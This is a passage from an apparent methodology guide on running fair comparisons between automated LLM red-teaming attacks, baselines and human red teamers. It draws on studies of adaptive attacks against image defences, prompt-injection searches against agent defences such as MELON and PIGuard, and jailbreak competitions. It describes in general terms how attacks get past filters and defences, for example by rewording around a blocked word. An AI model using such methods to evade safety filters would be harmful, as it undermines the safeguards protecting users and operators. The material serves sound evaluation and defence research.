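An equal number of trials isn't perfectly fair either. Forty trials can cover one setting thoroughly but only sample a few combinations of ten settings. The researcher should therefore plot the best result so far against the number of trials. If a baseline's curve is still improving at the end, or the best value of a setting lies at the edge of the range tried, the baseline probably needs more tuning. A fixed template with no settings may need almost no tuning, and the researcher has no reason to use calls on it just to equalise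 the totals.

Human effort is the hardest part to match, because researchers understand their own method far better than the older ones, and the number of trials doesn't measure this. A paper can at least report the number of trials, the search ranges, the amount of data and the hours of manual work for each method. If the new method had 400 trials and the baselines had ten, readers can then take that into account when interpreting a small lead.

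## Let the baselines adapt to the target

Tuning changes an attack's settings, but some targets require a change to the attack itself. Suppose the library adds a filter that rejects any message containing the word "culprit". The librarian notices this while developing her new method and makes it avoid the word. Her method then succeeds on 45 of 100 novels, while published templates, which all use the word, succeed on none. When she replaces "culprit" with "guilty person" in the templates, they succeed on 40. Nearly all of her method's lead came from her knowing about the filter, and that knowledge would have helped any method.

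Researchers who attack image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier, and their results give an idea of how large the effect can be.

### How weak attacks flattered defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a typical experiment, the attacker may change each pixel of a photograph by about 3% of its range, which people hardly notice, to make a classifier mistake a cat for something else. The attacker usually computes the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the model's error, and adjusts the image in many small steps. Researchers measure a defence by its accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still gets right, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

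In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless, intentionally or not, so the usual attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. The team broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors' strongest attack had left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the image and reduced the accuracy to zero.

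They recommended testing every new defence against an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and uses everything the threat model lets an attacker know. By 2020 almost all new defences had been tested this way, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 that they examined. The defences' designers had commonly reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own and needed no new techniques.

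One of the 13 defences was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Tiny changes to an image then make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the area around it. The inventors reported an accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps instead of 40, but it made no reliable progress. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at every step, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%. With 100 steps, this takes two million gradients per image, so the final attack was better suited to the defence but also needed far more computation.

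Another of the defences was so random that it misclassified an unchanged image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could have submitted the same image until the classifier made a mistake, which is the image version of repeated sampling.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

Designing an attack for every defence takes expertise and time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposes a standard set instead, called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks, three that use gradients and one that uses random search, with the same settings for every defence. AutoAttack counts a success if any of the four fools the classifier.

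AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 published models, and came within 0.03 points of it for the other. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. AutoAttack's computational budget was similar to the average in the original tests, so extra computation is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Using varied attacks mattered because a single attack could fail badly. Against one model, the first of the four attacks left accuracy at 89%, while two of the others reduced it to zero. Even the most reliable attack was sometimes more than 10 points behind the best.

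Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. The results for the k-Winners-Take-All defence support this. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one version from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, while an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the defence reduced it to almost zero.

### A weak rival flatters a new attack

A weak baseline makes a new attack look strong, just as a weak attack made a defence look strong in these studies. In both cases, the researcher has to adapt the older attack to the target.

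The analogy does not extend to effort. A defence should withstand every attack that the threat model permits, so one successful attack refutes the claim, even if it took a month to find. A claim that attack A beats attack B is different, because people can keep improving both. If an expert spends a month adapting B and an hour adapting A, a win for B is weak evidence that B is better. Comparisons between attacks therefore need effort that is equal as well as serious.

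Success is also easier to measure on images. An attack succeeds if the change to the pixels stays within a numerical limit and the classifier mislabels the image, whereas a judge has to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded.

Some of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list do apply to red-teaming. An attack is probably failing for technical reasons if random sampling finds successes that a guided search misses, or if giving the attack much more freedom doesn't help. A red-teaming researcher who sees PAIR lose to plain repetition, or sees a budget curve flatten early, should look for a fault before counting the result as a win.

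Another of their signs is less useful for language models. On images, an attack with full access to the model should beat one without it. But text comes in separate tokens, which makes gradients much harder to use, and Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. A correctly implemented GCG can therefore still lose to an attack that uses only the model's responses.

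### What equal conditions did to the rankings

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared image attacks with one another instead of using them to test defences. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward and backward passes. They scored each attack by comparing the smallest change it needed to fool the classifier with the smallest change that any of the attacks had found. An attack that always matched the best would score 100%.

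Only a few attacks scored near the top, and none reached 100%, although papers regularly present new attacks as improvements. The implementation could matter more than the choice of attack. APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% in one test with its inventors' code and about 26% with the version in a popular library. The library's version made five random starts by default instead of one, and used up its passes before it could look for smaller changes.

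On larger images, though, the inventors' code scored 36.2% and 39.1% in two tests, while another library's version scored 95.9% and 97%. That version used a different loss function, the quantity the attack is designed to increase. So a baseline can be weak even if the researcher follows the usual advice to start from the original code.

Cinà and colleagues ran nearly all the attacks with their default settings, so these scores describe the software as people download it and don't show what each attack could do after adaptation. With a larger budget, for example, the five random starts might be a sensible choice. The team did average the scores over several models so that an attack that suited only one wouldn't rank too high.

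Text attacks also need rules about which changes to allow. Before jailbreaks became common, many of these attacks replaced words with synonyms until a classifier's label changed, for example from negative review to positive. Papers that introduced a new search method often changed the rules at the same time. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) separated the two by running each search method under three sets of rules, based on different sources of synonyms. The table shows some of its results for restaurant and business reviews, with the language model BERT as the classifier.

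| Search method | Success, word-embedding rules | Success, WordNet rules | Success, HowNet rules | Average queries, word-embedding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 61 |
| Greedy: best single change each time | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% | 810 |
| Beam: keep the eight best texts | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 5,546 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 5,098 |
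| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 20,279 |

Changing the rules raised the greedy method's success rate by 54 points, while changing the search method under any one set of rules made a difference of at most 24 points. A paper that introduced a genetic algorithm with the HowNet rules could have reported a success rate of 89.3%, against 39.5% for greedy search with the word-embedding rules, even though greedy search is better under both sets of rules.

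The more complicated methods also gained little from their extra queries. Across all the tests, particle swarm used about 6.3 times as many queries as beam search (excluding one extreme case), but its success rate was only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in one.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that a published ranking of two attacks depended on the rules each attack followed. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), but it accepted a replacement word if its similarity to the original was at least 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. When both followed the same rules, the genetic search was more successful.

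This comparison also needs to account for the number of queries each method used. TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output. When Yoo and colleagues tested that ranking under the word-embedding rules, it succeeded on 33.7% of the reviews. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 37.6% but used 27 times as many queries.

Neither attack followed its own rules very well. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changed text kept its meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant they agreed it did. The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack. With rules strict enough to satisfy human readers, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also reports that most text attacks fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language.

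A jailbreak method can gain the same kind of advantage if it is allowed to weaken the request and the baselines are not. In the library example, an attack that is allowed to request "the main suspects" will succeed more often than one that has to get the culprit's name.

### One fixed text against an adaptive search

Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of adaptation on language models with AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent works with emails, calendars and other tools. AgentDojo includes ready-made attacks, one of which inserts the attacker's goal into a fixed text. They compared this attack with their own search on 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal.

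In each round of the search, an attacker model writes eight candidates. It then receives the target's responses to earlier candidates, along with a score from 1 to 10, and writes new ones. The search is limited to 800 queries per combination. The table's last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding combinations where the search failed.

| Target | Fixed text | Adaptive search | Median queries |
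|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with the MELON defence | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Beating the fixed text would be very weak evidence that a new method works well. If the method succeeded on 40% of the combinations against Gemini-2.5 Pro, it would be 10 points ahead of the fixed text and 60 points behind the search. Against GPT-5 Mini, a single success would be enough to beat the fixed text. The fixed text had also been public for about a year when GPT-5 Mini appeared, so the model's developer may have trained it to resist that text.

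The fixed text also doesn't reliably show which targets are weak. PIGuard and MELON look equally good against it, but the search succeeds much more often against MELON. These models are from 2025, so the rates themselves may not hold for current ones.

Adaptation can't be credited with the whole gap, because the search also had far more attempts. If each candidate took one query, the median of 13 queries against undefended Gemini-2.5 Pro is less than two rounds, so half of the successes came when the attacker model had seen little or no feedback. Writing a dozen different texts without seeing any responses might have worked nearly as well. Feedback probably mattered more against GPT-5 Mini, where the median of 58 queries is about seven rounds. An ablation that removes feedback would show how much it contributed.

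The MELON results show more directly how much information about a defence helps an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded on 76% of the combinations without information about the defence, and on 95% when the attacker model had information about how MELON worked. A new method with that information could beat an equally good baseline without it by 19 points.

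Nasr and colleagues were testing whether the defences could fail, so they had no reason to match budgets. They also criticise other researchers for running general attacks such as GCG against a new defence without adapting them to it. The same criticism applies when a paper uses unadapted GCG as the baseline for a new attack.

### Giving every method the same chance to adapt

A fair comparison lets each main baseline use whatever the new method's inventors learned about the target. The researcher should match four things:

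- **The development targets.** If the inventors improved their method on three chatbots, they should adapt the baselines on the same three, with the same requests and a similar number of calls and working hours.
- **The information about the target.** If the new method's attacker model reads a description of the defence, PAIR's attacker model should read it too.
- **The feedback.** A search that sees full responses and a score from 1 to 10 can build on a near miss, but one that only learns "success" or "failure" can't. When a filter reports how suspicious a message looks, every method that can use the number should receive it.
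- **The permitted changes.** The same limits on the prompt and on rewording the request should apply to every method.

An adapted baseline should still be recognisable as the original method. Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as a loop with four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the best and update the search. A researcher can change PAIR's instructions, its score or its number of parallel streams and still call it an adapted version of PAIR, but replacing the whole loop with a genetic algorithm would make it a different method.

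As with tuning, the final test should include new targets, since the library's word filter may be a peculiarity of one chatbot.

An attack carefully adapted to one defence may be useless against another, so the researcher has to decide what the claim is about. If users are supposed to run the method as it comes, she should fix both methods before she sees the new target. If a real attacker would study each target first, she should give both methods the same allowance for doing so. For example, she could give each method 1,000 calls and one working day on 20 novels with a new chatbot, and then test both on 100 other novels. This second approach compares how well the methods can be adapted, so it is closer to the adaptive attacks on image defences.

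When a method changes its prompts in response to the target during the final test, that is part of its ordinary search, so its calls to the target count toward the test budget. The allowance covers only what happens before the test.

### When there are too many baselines to adapt by hand

Adapting six baselines to four targets, at one day per pairing, would take 24 working days. That is a serious objection to adapting them, especially for a small team, and a researcher who rushes the work may do it badly. Tramèr and colleagues offer no shortcut, because they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks and that every defence needs its own analysis.

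AutoAttack is evidence that a standard set of attacks can still achieve much of what attacks adapted to the target do, and the field now uses both. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the RobustBench leaderboard, which covers more than 120 defences and lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The same paper uses a program to choose the attacks in the set, which Croce and Hein had done by hand.

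A standard set of baselines for language models would have to consist of search procedures. AutoAttack has fixed settings, but it computes a new change for each image and model. A fixed collection of prompts doesn't adapt to the target, and the AgentDojo text shows how weak such a baseline can become.

The search by Nasr and colleagues is a reasonable candidate for the set. They used the same algorithm for all the AgentDojo targets without tuning its settings, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. With a limit of 200, the 80 combinations would take at most 16,000 queries per target. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the team considers the search less reliable than the standard image attacks. Human attackers in the team's own competition succeeded where the search had failed. Coding agents like those in *Claudini* could do some of the adapting, as long as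 the new method and the baselines get the same help.

A practical compromise is to run a small standard set of attacks on every target and adapt only the strongest one or two baselines by hand. Together, the attacks in the set should get the same budget as the new method. If the new method has 100 target calls per request, four attacks could have 25 each, and a request counts as a success if any of them succeeds. This split disadvantages searches that start slowly, so the researcher should also run the best attack in the set with all 100 calls.

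The manual work should go to the targets where the new method has its largest lead, because a large lead can mean that the baseline hit an obstacle that the new method happens to avoid. A few hours of reading the baseline's failed attempts may be enough to find it. In the library example, the librarian would soon notice that the filter had rejected every template before it reached the chatbot.

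## Compare with human red teamers

Some papers claim that an automated method does better than human red teamers. The baseline in such a claim depends on who the people were, how many took part and what resources they had, because people have no default settings to copy.

Suppose the librarian's new method extracts the culprit from 60 of 100 novels. She also has results from 40 volunteers who each tried every novel, from two professional red teamers whom she hired for a week, and from a file of prompts that worked in last year's competition. With invented numbers, her method can look excellent or poor:

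| Human baseline | Novels | Method's lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average volunteer | 15 | +45 | What a typical user manages |
| Best volunteer | 55 | +5 | What one talented person manages |
| Any of the 40 volunteers | 92 | −32 | What a crowd finds between them |
| Professional team | 70 | −10 | What a company can buy |
| Last year's prompts | 5 | +55 | Whether old human attacks still work |

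The right baseline depends on the claim. A company that wants to replace its contractors should compare the method with a professional team. A developer about to release a chatbot to the public should compare the method with a crowd, because one user who finds a working prompt can post it for everyone. The average volunteer's results help predict how often ordinary users will get around a rule, but they are a weak baseline for a claim about red teaming.

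The best volunteer's score is partly luck, like the score of the best of several templates, unless the librarian uses one set of novels to choose the volunteer and a different set to measure the score.

A crowd's success rate rises as more people join, even if none of them is skilled. If each person has an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, the K-attempt formula gives a crowd of 100 a 95% chance.

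Together, the participants in a large competition can break every model even if most of their attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model, but only 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about another public competition, reports that participants broke every agent but caused only one policy violation per 25 chats. An automated method that succeeded in 10% of its attempts would have a higher success rate than the participants in either competition, but could still miss most of the attacks they found.

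### One competition, several verdicts

The competition run by Nasr and colleagues is the most useful published example, because they compared the same automated search with all the human competitors combined and with individual competitors. They set 40 challenges based on AgentDojo and offered $20,000 in prizes. Competitors submitted a text and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed the text. The platform then reported whether the attack had worked.

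They had results from both the competition and their own adaptive search for 29 scenarios, each a combination of a defence and a model. They counted a scenario as broken by the crowd if any participant broke it.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

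The search did clearly worse than the crowd, slightly worse than the best individual, and better than the other two people. It trailed the best individual by only about two scenarios, so a little luck could have reversed that result. Only three people tried every scenario, and they were probably keener than most. We can't tell from this how the search would compare with a typical skilled attacker.

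Nasr and colleagues caution that up to about 500 people worked on a scenario independently, while the search ran once, without restarting. The search's results vary a lot between runs, so they expect that several runs would have helped it significantly. If each further run broke 69% of the remaining scenarios, two runs would break 90% of all scenarios and three would break 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because the remaining scenarios are likely to be the difficult ones.

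People also spent much more time on some scenarios than on others, whereas the search had the same limit for every scenario. Nasr and colleagues write that the comparison would have been more reliable if every person had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

Finally, an attempt can take a person much longer than a program. Nasr and colleagues report that people needed fewer queries, with the best participant needing as few as 50. But a person may think for several minutes before each query, and a program can send hundreds in that time. The crowd's total is also far larger than any one participant's. If 100 people each send 50 queries, the target has answered 5,000.

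Other differences favoured the search. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score. Competitors didn't know that there might be a defence, and they saw each model under a false name. On the platform, competitors also had to do more than the comparison required. To score points, they had to make the agent finish both the user's task and the attacker's, and each token they used reduced their score.

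The same competition shows why the average attempt is a poor measure. Nasr and colleagues ran each scenario with and without its defence and calculated the share of submissions that succeeded. In 17 of the 30 pairings of a defence and a model, the rate was higher with the defence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spotlighting appears to have raised it from 28.8% to 43.7%. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or people may have practised on one before trying the other. Either is more plausible than so many defences making their models easier to attack. People who had already succeeded also had a reason to keep submitting shorter texts, which would also change the rate.

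### People who write programs

Mulla and colleagues found the opposite, with automated approaches ahead of manual ones by 69.5% to 47.6%. However, both groups were people. Users in the automated group had written or run a program, usually with some steering along the way. The study therefore provides evidence about whether human red teamers should automate, but very little about whether a program could replace them.

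The data came from Crucible, a website where users try to extract secrets from protected language models, and covers 400 days up to March 2025. The success rates are the share of user-challenge pairs that ended in a solution, so a user who solved a challenge on the 600th attempt counts as one success. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded, and 41% of users never solved a challenge.

Nobody asked the users whether they had automated their attacks, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the logs:

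1. They divided each user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than five minutes.
2. Simple rules labelled the clear cases. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, was automated. One with ten or fewer was manual.
3. A classifier trained on these cases and on 159 sessions that the researchers had labelled looked at the number of requests, the regularity of their timing and similar features.
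4. Two language models read the sessions that the classifier considered suspicious.

One model flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other flagged 881, so their labels differed on hundreds of sessions. The final data had 868 automated sessions out of 19,823. If a user had both kinds of session on the same challenge, the study counted that user-challenge pair as automated. These mixed pairs made up more than half of the automated group and succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated pairs.

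Users chose for themselves whether to automate. Apart from being more skilled, those who did may have picked easier challenges or tried harder.

The study's results for each challenge can be used to test whether the automated users picked easier ones. If the manual users had attempted the 30 challenges in the same proportions as the automated users, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. Two challenges had very few manual users, none of whom succeeded. Leaving those two out gives about 54% for manual work and 71% for automated work. So the choice of challenges explains little of the gap.

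The data can't separate skill from the benefit of automation, but effort is a likely explanation for much of the gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The labelling rules add to the problem because they counted a user who tried three prompts and gave up as manual. If 30% of the manual pairs were people who gave up like this, the manual success rate without them would be 47.6 / 70 = 68%, which is nearly the automated rate. The true share could be much lower. A fairer analysis would compare automated users with manual users who had made, say, at least 100 attempts. Comparing the same person's results with and without a program would be better still.

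Manual users had a higher success rate than automated users on five of the 30 challenges. The largest difference was on "librarian" (41% against 25%), but only about four people had automated their attacks on it. The other four differences were at most 9 percentage points, and the automated groups were small there too, so this is weak evidence that people are better than automation at any particular kind of challenge.

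Speed is the clearer human advantage. Among users who succeeded, the median time was 1.5 minutes for manual users and 11.6 minutes for automated users. Mulla and colleagues point out that this is partly selection, since people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in five minutes. By category, people were about 13 minutes faster on challenges that called for systematic exploration, and programs were about 12 minutes faster on those where the model was connected to another system, such as a database. Mulla and colleagues associate the human advantage with creative reasoning, which doesn't fit these timings well.

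### Half an hour and unlimited turns

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) strongly influenced the view that people are much better attackers than programs. The study tested four defences for Llama 3 8B with 240 HarmBench requests. Experienced red teamers had up to 30 minutes per request. If one person succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result.

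| Success rate | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR alone | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0.0% |

These are large gaps, but the two sides didn't have equal conditions:

| | Human red teamers | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Unlimited within the time | One |
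| Access to the model | Chat only, with a choice of three temperatures | Chat only for four attacks, full access for two |
| Limit | 30 minutes per person | Default settings from HarmBench |
| Adaptation | Learned each defence's habits over many requests | None |
| Approval of a success | A human reviewer and GPT-4o, after the red teamer's own check | A human reviewer and GPT-4o |

The most important difference is the number of turns. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one message, but the automated attacks could send only one, so we can't tell from the study whether the red teamers won because they were people or because they could hold a conversation. Crescendo would have been a much better baseline. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it was close to their threat model, but its code wasn't public at the time. The CYGNET comparison is even weaker,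 because its automated results come from the defence's original paper and may have used a different system prompt.

The judging was slightly stricter for the human red teamers. After reviewers accepted a human success, GPT-4o also had to approve it, and it rejected 6% to 12% of these successes. Two of the automated attacks also had access to the model's weights, which the human red teamers did not have.

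Li and colleagues caution against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior. They add that human work cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. The evidence is strong for their main claim, that defences tested only against single messages were weaker than they looked. Their comparison of people with programs mostly applies to automated attacks that are now old.

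### Stored attacks and a trained attacker

By July 2026, the published results seemed to have reversed, but both the attacker and the human baseline had changed. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a prompt-injection competition, while people succeeded in 13%.

The scenarios came from the competition with 464 participants. According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red, the company took scenarios that already contained a participant's attack, removed that attack and had its own models write a new one. GPT-5.1 was the target. So the human figure is an average over stored attacks, and no red teamer competed directly with GPT-Red. GPT-Red could test attacks on the target, study the results and revise before submitting its final version.

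The same test had a more informative second baseline, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When it wrote a single attack for each scenario without access to the target, its success rate was about the same as the human one. It did significantly better when it could also query the target. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from being able to test and revise attacks. GPT-Red still did better than GPT-5.5 when both had this kind of access, so its training also helped.

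OpenAI notes that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red teamers, who may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that it wouldn't. A test with fixed scenarios can't measure this ability. To compare people and programs on it, a researcher would have to let both choose their own goals.

Stored attacks are cheap and easy to rerun, but they have several weaknesses as a baseline:

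- They age. When OpenAI reran the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, none really succeeded. GPT-Red had a success rate of just under 4% against the same model in the same kind of scenario. A new method with a single success would beat the stored attacks, but might be far worse than a person who was working on GPT-5.6 today.
- Their strength depends on the model they were written for. In the competition with 464 participants, attacks that had worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.
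- They can't react. A person who gets an unexpected answer changes the next message, but a stored conversation continues as if nothing had happened.
- They often get fewer chances. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, replayed the human conversations that Li and colleagues had collected and compared them with automatic rewrites. Each human conversation produced one final response for the judge. For the rewrites, the headline comparison kept the best of three.

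"Better than human red teamers" is a claim about people who can see the target and respond to it. A paper that uses stored attacks as its baseline should therefore call them stored attacks and give their date and original target.

### Recruiting and paying the people

A fair comparison with human red teamers starts by identifying which people the claim is about. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human red teamers by how they are paid, what expertise they need and how they are connected to the organiser. Its examples include employed specialists, outsourced contractors, gig workers and unpaid volunteers. Readers learn much more about a baseline when a paper reports these three facts than when it only describes the red teamers as "human".

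If the claim is about professionals, the researcher can test candidates on a few scenarios that aren't part of the comparison, and should report how many passed. One expert isn't enough, because skill varies so much. The inventors of the new method are a poor choice even if skilled, since their method looks better when the human red teamers do worse.

General red-teaming experience may not be enough. Most of the red teamers in the study by Li and colleagues had tested at least three leading models before release. They still struggled to extract specialised biology knowledge within 30 minutes, because none of them had technical experience in that field. Li and colleagues had to remove the time limit for that part and let the red teamers choose their own questions, with a total of 240 hours.

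Pay affects what red teamers try to do. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the winner got $8,000 and the person in seventh place got $250. The shortest successful text on each challenge earned another $200. Such prizes are good for attracting talent and collecting varied attacks. But someone who has fallen behind has little reason to spend another hour on a hard scenario, and rewarding short texts is a distraction if the study only measures success. An hourly wage with a fixed bonus for each scenario broken is better for a comparison.

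People also need practice. If the inventors developed their method on 50 novels, the red teamers should be able to practise on the same 50, with the same description of the defence. Zhang, Suh and colleagues suggest training new red teamers with material that gradually becomes more severe, because the work can cause distress and fatigue. Red teamers should also be able to take breaks and skip topics, both because this is decent treatment and because a tired person's results are a poor measure of what people can do.

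### The same scenarios, feedback and stopping rule

Each person and each run of the program should face the same scenarios, with the same version of the target and the same judge. The librarian could use 40 new novels and recruit 12 red teamers:

1. Every red teamer tries every novel, in a different random order, so that tiredness and learning don't always affect the same ones.
2. People and program receive the same feedback. If the program sees full responses and a score from 1 to 10, people see them too.
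3. The interface lets people save prompts, return to an earlier point in a conversation and resend a message without retyping it.
4. Work on a novel stops at the first success that the judge accepts, after 50 target calls or after 30 minutes. Someone who gives up early is recorded as a failure, with the time and calls spent.
5. The red teamers don't share what they find, unless the claim is about a team.
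6. The program runs 12 times from independent starting points, with 50 calls per novel in each run.

The comparison needs a rule about learning between scenarios. A person who succeeds in one scenario will try the same idea in the next, while many programs start afresh each time. Letting people learn is fair if the program may also keep a memory. If the program has no memory, the paper should mention this difference.

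With 12 people and 12 runs, the librarian can compare the average person with the average run, all the people with all the runs, and groups of any size in between. She can use the formula that estimates success within k attempts from a longer run, replacing attempts with people. If three of the 12 people broke a particular novel, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one of them is 25% for one person, 75% for four people and 100% for all 12. Averaging these chances over the 40 novels gives a curve for people, and the same calculation on the runs gives one for the program. Readers can then see whether the program is equivalent to one person, to five or to none of the group sizes tested.

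A limit of 50 calls suits people better than programs, which can easily make hundreds. The librarian should therefore also run the program for longer and report that result separately, as the comparison at equal cost or equal time.

### Results per hour and per dollar

Researchers often report only the time that successful attacks took, which makes human effort hard to measure. In the study by Li and colleagues, successful attacks on the RR defence took 13.9 minutes on average, but the red teamers also failed on 116 of the 240 requests. If each failure took one person the full 30 minutes, they had 124 successes in about 87 hours, or 1.4 an hour, compared with more than four an hour if only the time spent on successful attacks is counted. Some failures involved more than one person, so the real rate may have been lower than 1.4.

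Published prices for expert work are rare. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) employed seven experts for a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000 (roughly $140 an hour). The experts attacked four models in AgentDojo's banking tasks and could see the responses and tool calls. They worked alongside two automated attackers, and the paper's main results pool all the successful attacks. Pooling is sensible for testing a defence, but it can't show which attacker was better, so a comparison has to report each attacker's results separately before combining them.

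At $140 an hour, the librarian's costs might look like this, with invented results for the 40 novels:

| | Novels | Person-hours | Total cost | Cost per novel | Novels per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 30 | 20 | $2,800 | $93 | 1.5 |
| Program, one run | 24 | 5 | $760 | $32 | 4.8 |
| Program, ten runs | 27 | 5 | $1,300 | $48 | 5.4 |

Setting up the program and checking its results takes five hours, and each run costs $60 in model calls. The program is much cheaper per novel, but the professionals break more novels. Ten runs narrow the gap without closing it, at less than half the professionals' cost. She could keep running the program until its total cost also reaches $2,800, which would show whether it catches up or has reached its limit.

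Cost per success can mislead if one side finds only the easy cases. A program that broke three novels for $6 would have the lowest cost per success in the table but be nearly useless. The paper should therefore plot the number of novels broken against both money spent and hours worked, as it would for target calls.

Developing the program takes time only once, as does training an attacker model, so the same break-even calculation applies. The comparison should also include the cost of recruiting and training people.

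### People who use AI tools

Many red teamers now use language models in their own work, so "human" and "automated" are no longer separate categories. As early as 2024, a red teamer in the study by Li and colleagues reported using another chatbot to write attack material. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some competitors submitted their attempts with a script. A ban on these tools is hard to enforce when people work from home, and it would make the baseline less realistic, because professionals would normally use them.

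The best solution is to make the tools part of the experiment. The librarian could provide an approved assistant and record every call to it. Each red teamer would use the assistant on 20 of the novels, chosen at random, and work without it on the other 20. She could then compare people alone, people with the assistant, and the program alone. The assistant's calls and cost would count towards the budget of the people who used it.

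She should analyse the results by the condition she assigned each person to, even if some people ignored the assistant. Comparing people by what they chose to do would mix the effect of the tool with their reasons for choosing it. The Crucible data have this problem, because many users had both manual and automated sessions on the same challenge, and some had probably turned to a program only because they were stuck.

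If the assistant is the new method, the comparison tests whether the method helps a skilled person. A program that does worse than professionals on its own may still help them break more novels in the same 30 minutes. A company that plans to keep its red team would care more about that than about whether the program can outperform the team on its own.

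## Choose baselines for claims about variety

Some researchers claim that their method finds more kinds of failure, even if it succeeds less often. To check this claim, a reviewer needs to know how the researchers measured variety and whether a much simpler way of getting varied attacks would have done as well.

### What the measures count

Self-BLEU, a common measure of variety in wording, is the average overlap in short word sequences between each prompt and the others. Researchers usually subtract it from 1 so that a higher score means more variety. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses this score as its main measure of diversity. But replacing words with synonyms raises the score without revealing any new weakness.

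Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The distance between two prompts is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives the formula for the mean distance over all pairs of n prompts:

mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, for all pairs with i < j.

Irrelevant text can raise this score too. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that their attacker model could increase its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. Changing the topic has a similar effect, since the same trick applied to two novels gives two quite different texts.

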